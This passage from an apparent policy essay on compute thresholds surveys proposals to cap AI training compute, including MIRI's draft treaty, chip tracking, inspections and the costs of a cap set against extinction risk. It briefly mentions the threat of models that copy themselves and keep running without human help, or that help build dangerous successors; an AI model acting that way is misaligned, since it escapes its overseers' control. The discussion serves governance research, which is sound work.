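| One test | 8 | 9 |
| Both tests ("and") | 6.4 | 0.9 |
| Either test ("or") | 9.6 | 17.1 |

Requiring several tests to be met together suits heavy duties, which do the most damage when they fall on harmless developers. For light duties, such as notification, meeting any one test should be enough, because the greater danger is missing someone. California's upper tier applies only to developers that meet both a training compute test and a revenue test. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model for its capabilities or reach even if it is below the compute threshold.

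Combining two tests helps less when both misclassify the same models. Training compute and research spending both tend to pick out the richest companies, so a cheap but dangerous model would probably fall below both thresholds. Covering any model that meets either a compute threshold or a test of capability or reach would catch more of what compute misses. The two tests can also apply at different times, with compute triggering security duties before training and user numbers triggering checks for bias after release.

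Vanschoren and Hobbhahn and colleagues propose testing in stages. This is a way of joining tests with "and", because a system must cross the threshold on the cheap first test before it gets the next one. The first threshold should therefore be low, so that it doesn't screen out hazardous systems.

Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to start with the purpose of the rule. If they want to protect start-ups, they can exempt companies with few employees or little revenue. If they want to prevent misuse, they should look at test results for the abilities that could be misused. If they are worried about large-scale disruption, the number of users is a better guide. They should consider only afterwards how early and easily the quantity can be measured, and whether outsiders can check it.

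They conclude that no single measure is adequate. Training compute should not be used alone, and works best as an easy first filter. They consider tests of risk and measures of actual impact more promising for safety rules, but not yet ready. American law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million, which a laboratory can measure directly. For AI, experts still disagree about which tests to trust, and nobody has good figures on the use of open models. Third-party audits and better monitoring of the market could help.

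Bommasani and colleagues also want lawmakers to let regulators replace the measure itself, as well as change the number. The European Commission already has some of this power, but California's officials do not.

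## Proposals to put a hard limit on training compute

Unlike the triggers in current AI law, a cap would forbid training above a certain amount of compute, however safe the developer believed the model to be. A milder version would allow such training with permission. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that today's duty to notify could grow into a system in which developers submit evidence that a planned run is acceptably safe and a regulator decides whether it may begin. Regulators already approve rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments this way.

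Triggers and caps also tend to move in opposite directions over time. Belfield expects the 10²⁶ FLOP trigger to rise, so that it covers only a few frontier models. People who design caps mostly expect to lower them, because they want to keep everyone below a certain level of capability.

### A draft treaty with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP

MIRI's Technical Governance Team has written a full draft treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to stop anyone from building AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until it can be done safely, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition. Its rules for training would be:

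| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, and approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

The ban would start at 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had already passed that level by mid-2025. People could keep running those models, since nobody can recall every copy of the open ones. The separate limit on further training would stop developers from making large changes to them.

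The count would include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any other computation that adjusts the parameters. Developers would count the operations they performed or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so they could not halve the total by switching to 8-bit numbers.

Before a run above 10²² FLOP, the developer would have to show its code and data to the coalition's technical body. Inspectors at the data centre from both countries would each have to approve the run in writing after checking that it used only methods on an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

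To prevent secret training, the draft requires owners to keep any cluster of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

The head of the technical body could change the limits at once if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the coalition's council, which would begin with only the United States and China, approved it. The technical body could also exempt safety tests, self-driving cars, medical technology and other activities it judged safe, even above 10²⁴ FLOP. Either country could veto an exemption.

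### The pause button and the higher limits

A few months earlier, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) had described a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would let governments halt large training runs. The paper mentions 10²⁵ FLOP as a figure that regulatory proposals often cite, but does not clearly adopt it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists it as the Compute Pause Button's strict limit, which would leave smaller runs lawful.

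This proposal relies more on the chips themselves. Tamper-proof counters would stop a chip at a set number of operations, or the chip would run only with a valid licence. Sellers would have to verify their customers' identities, and auditors would review supply chains and computing logs. Most of the hardware still has to be developed. Ansari notes that the H100 already counts its operations, but the counters are meant for finding faults and are not tamper-resistant. He cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough.

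A panel of experts would revise the limit regularly. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering it whenever a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than any model before it. They would add a large safety margin because such tests are imprecise.

Two other plans set the ban much higher. Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes an international agency that would agree on a limit with member states and could lower it to compensate for better algorithms. Hardware would report its use directly to the agency. *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, has the same two levels for training. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the figures:

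| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Licence or monitoring above | Cluster speed prohibited above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | None |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | None |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s |

The limits on computing speed back up the limits on total compute. A cluster running at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s would take about three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP.

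The highest proposed limit is a thousand times the lowest. A ban on training above 10²⁷ FLOP would mainly affect future models, while a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP would end training that many companies already do.

Papers from the summer of 2026 develop the idea of a cap without proposing new figures. Koopmanschap and Barten study how to detect violations of a cap, whatever its level. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks how governments could lose the ability to impose a cap, and Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks how a cap should end. Both of these papers start from MIRI's draft.

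### Why the proposals limit compute and not capability

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests for dangerous abilities cover only dangers somebody has thought of. Compute is a cruder measure, but a government can act on it before the model exists.

A trigger can also apply before training, so the need to act early does not alone justify a ban. The case for a ban also depends on the claim that nobody can reliably undo the creation of a dangerous model. Barnett points out that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. The parameters of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, and ordinary training leaves copies on many machines. A government that had deleted every copy might still be unable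 to prove it to a rival. Barnett also worries about models that are harmless themselves but good enough at AI research to help build a dangerous successor.

This argument is strongest for a model that someone could steal, or that could do harm inside the company before anyone had tested it. It is much weaker where the harm would come from public use, because if the developer can keep the model secure, a regulator can allow the training, test the model and forbid its release.

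An official deciding whether to permit a training run still has to predict the abilities of a model that nobody has trained. MIRI's draft partly avoids this by allowing only familiar methods for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

Finke considers banning capabilities directly, such as a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. Such a ban would not need loosening later, because it would target the danger itself. But nobody has yet written a definition of such abilities that would withstand determined efforts to evade it. Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, a numerical limit that left less room for dispute about which tests were allowed.

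The two governments could at least calculate what a 150-kiloton bomb would do. Proponents of a compute cap believe that harm rises steeply past some point, which is the case where Weitzman's analysis favours a fixed quantity, but they do not know where that point is. Scher and colleagues therefore set their limit below the level at which they expect danger from current methods. The less anyone knows about where the danger begins, the larger this margin has to be, and the more training the cap forbids that would have been harmless.

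### Forgone benefits and how a limit would end

Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and surrender the American lead. They reply that people could keep using existing models and developers could keep building specialised systems for work such as drug discovery. This would preserve much of what AI does today, but the world would still lose what more capable general models might have done, which is probably the larger loss.

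Finke assumes that the countries signing an agreement would expect unrestricted AI to bring a substantial and lasting rise in economic growth, so they would want to know how the limit could be raised. None of the treaties he surveyed, on subjects from nuclear weapons to the ozone layer, specifies conditions under which the whole treaty would end. He proposes a five-year term, during which a new organisation would work out what conditions must be met before larger training runs are safe. If governments could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit for two years or let it lapse.

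A country could also leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke bases this period on the fastest frontier data centre built so far, which took about four months. If a country outside the agreement started building one, members would have time to respond.

Finke recognises that if companies expect the limit to lapse after five years, they could spend that time preparing to train much larger models the day after. Scher and colleagues think a pause of that length might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, because nobody knows how long it will take to learn to control such systems.

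### A falling limit and restrictions on research

Like any threshold meant to hold capability constant, a cap has to fall as methods improve. If efficiency tripled every year, MIRI's limit would fall in a little over four years to 10²² FLOP, the level below which the draft now requires no report. Within three years, the largest cluster allowed outside monitored facilities would shrink from 16 H100 chips to less than one. Barnett thinks limits on compute would probably become unworkable once a single consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model.

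Scher and colleagues propose to slow this decline by restricting research. Their draft would prohibit or closely supervise work that makes general-purpose training much more efficient, spreads training across unmonitored computers, or improves AI chips. Officials could interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Laws with triggers do not need such measures, because they are not meant to stop capability from rising.

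Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but consider it necessary, because capability could keep rising through better methods if only compute were capped. They cite two precedents. Since 1946, American law has treated much information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen produces it. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed not to carry out certain especially dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA.

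Both precedents covered narrower subjects than AI methods. The treaty would encourage work on models for medical diagnosis, but a better way to train one might also work for a general-purpose model. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to track. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and developing a new approach might take only a few researchers and ordinary computers. Barnett adds that monitoring human researchers would achieve far less once AI systems could do the research.

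A repressive government could also use such powers. Scher and colleagues answer that superintelligence controlled by a few people would threaten freedom more than inspectors and chip registers would. This argument will persuade only readers who already think superintelligence is likely without a treaty.

### Enforcing a limit between rival states

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A cap therefore needs to cover at least the United States and China, and each would want proof that the other had no hidden chips.

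Koopmanschap and Barten find that hidden chips are the hardest part of the problem. A facility with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. One researcher's satellite-image classifier found every data centre in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts and missed all four that drew less. The cooling units for 1,000 chips look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the facility.

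The level of the cap determines how much a small hidden facility matters. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume for 16 chips, 1,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days, and the container would take about four months. The 1,000 chips would need 32 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. The lower cap gives more protection if everyone obeys it, but it is far easier to break in secret.

Koopmanschap and Barten are more hopeful about new chips. TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would have to search only for those sold before the agreement, though there could still be many. Epoch AI could name the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten think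 roughly a million would remain unaccounted for after further tracing.

MIRI's draft would protect whistleblowers and allow inspections of suspected sites at 24 hours' notice, up to 20 times a year in each country. But every member of the council would have to consent to an inspection, so the United States and China could each block inspections on their own territory. Each would then have to rely on its own spies and satellites to monitor the other.

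If a country persists, the draft allows sanctions, then sabotage, and as a last resort military strikes on data centres, including those of countries that never signed. Members would promise not to treat a justified strike as aggression, but a country outside the treaty would have made no such promise and could respond with force. Scher and colleagues reply that states already act this way against nuclear programmes, and that stating the consequences openly makes it less likely that anyone will have to impose them.

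The history of arms control gives some support to both sides. Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. Finke describes a less encouraging case, the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of warships. Several countries violated its spirit or its terms before Japan announced that it would leave.

Scher and colleagues concede that neither the US nor the Chinese government is worried enough to sign such a treaty. They would begin with measures to build trust and share information. Barnett recommends that governments keep the option open by tracking chips and developing ways to monitor their use, which he expects to cost relatively little.

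### What a cap must assume about the harm

Under the rule for placing a line, a cap is worth having if the probability of the harm times the loss the cap would avoid exceeds the cap's cost. Suppose, for illustration, that a worldwide cap lasts five years and costs $1 trillion a year in forgone benefits, a little under 1% of world output. The table shows how much the cap would have to reduce the probability of disaster to justify the $5 trillion cost.

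| Harm | Loss | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|
| One catastrophe at the minimum in California's law | $1 billion | Impossible, even from 100% to 0 |
| A disaster on the scale of a severe pandemic | $20 trillion | 25 percentage points |
| The death of 8 billion people, at $1 million each | $8,000 trillion | 0.06 percentage points |

The harms that existing laws mostly address therefore cannot justify a cap this expensive unless it would prevent thousands of them. Otherwise, the justification has to be either a high chance of a worldwide disaster or at least a small chance of human extinction.

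Two people can agree completely about how well compute predicts capability, and that a cap would cut the probability of extinction from AI by a tenth, yet disagree about whether the cap is worthwhile. If the first puts that probability at 10%, the cap lowers it by one percentage point, sixteen times the reduction needed to justify the cap. If the second puts it at 0.1%, the cap lowers it by 0.01 points, about a sixth of the reduction needed. A better proxy could make the cap cheaper by exempting harmless models, but it would not help them determine which probability is right.

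Scher and colleagues base their argument on a risk of about 10%, which they say many experts accept. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Most respondents gave a lower figure, and all the answers were judgements about something that has never happened.

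The share of disasters that a cap would prevent is just as uncertain. If the cap only postponed the danger by five years, it would prevent little of the loss. Its supporters have to assume that researchers would use the time to learn how to control advanced AI, and that no hidden project would build it before they did.

The same reasoning applies to the choice between 10²⁷ and 10²⁴ FLOP. The lower limit is worth the extra restrictions only if the models between the two levels add enough risk. Dozens of models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025 without causing anything like the disasters in the table, which suggests the risk at that level was low with the methods of the time. Scher and colleagues answer that later methods will make models of that size more capable. But if their restrictions on research worked, methods would improve much more slowly, weakening the reason to set the limit so low.

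Finke expects governments to divide in the same way. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis leading to nuclear war at one in three or more, and Finke thinks such fears explain why countries later accepted international inspection of their nuclear sites. He assumes that governments negotiating a limit on AI would see the danger as comparable. A government that did not would have little reason to accept foreign inspectors in its data centres.
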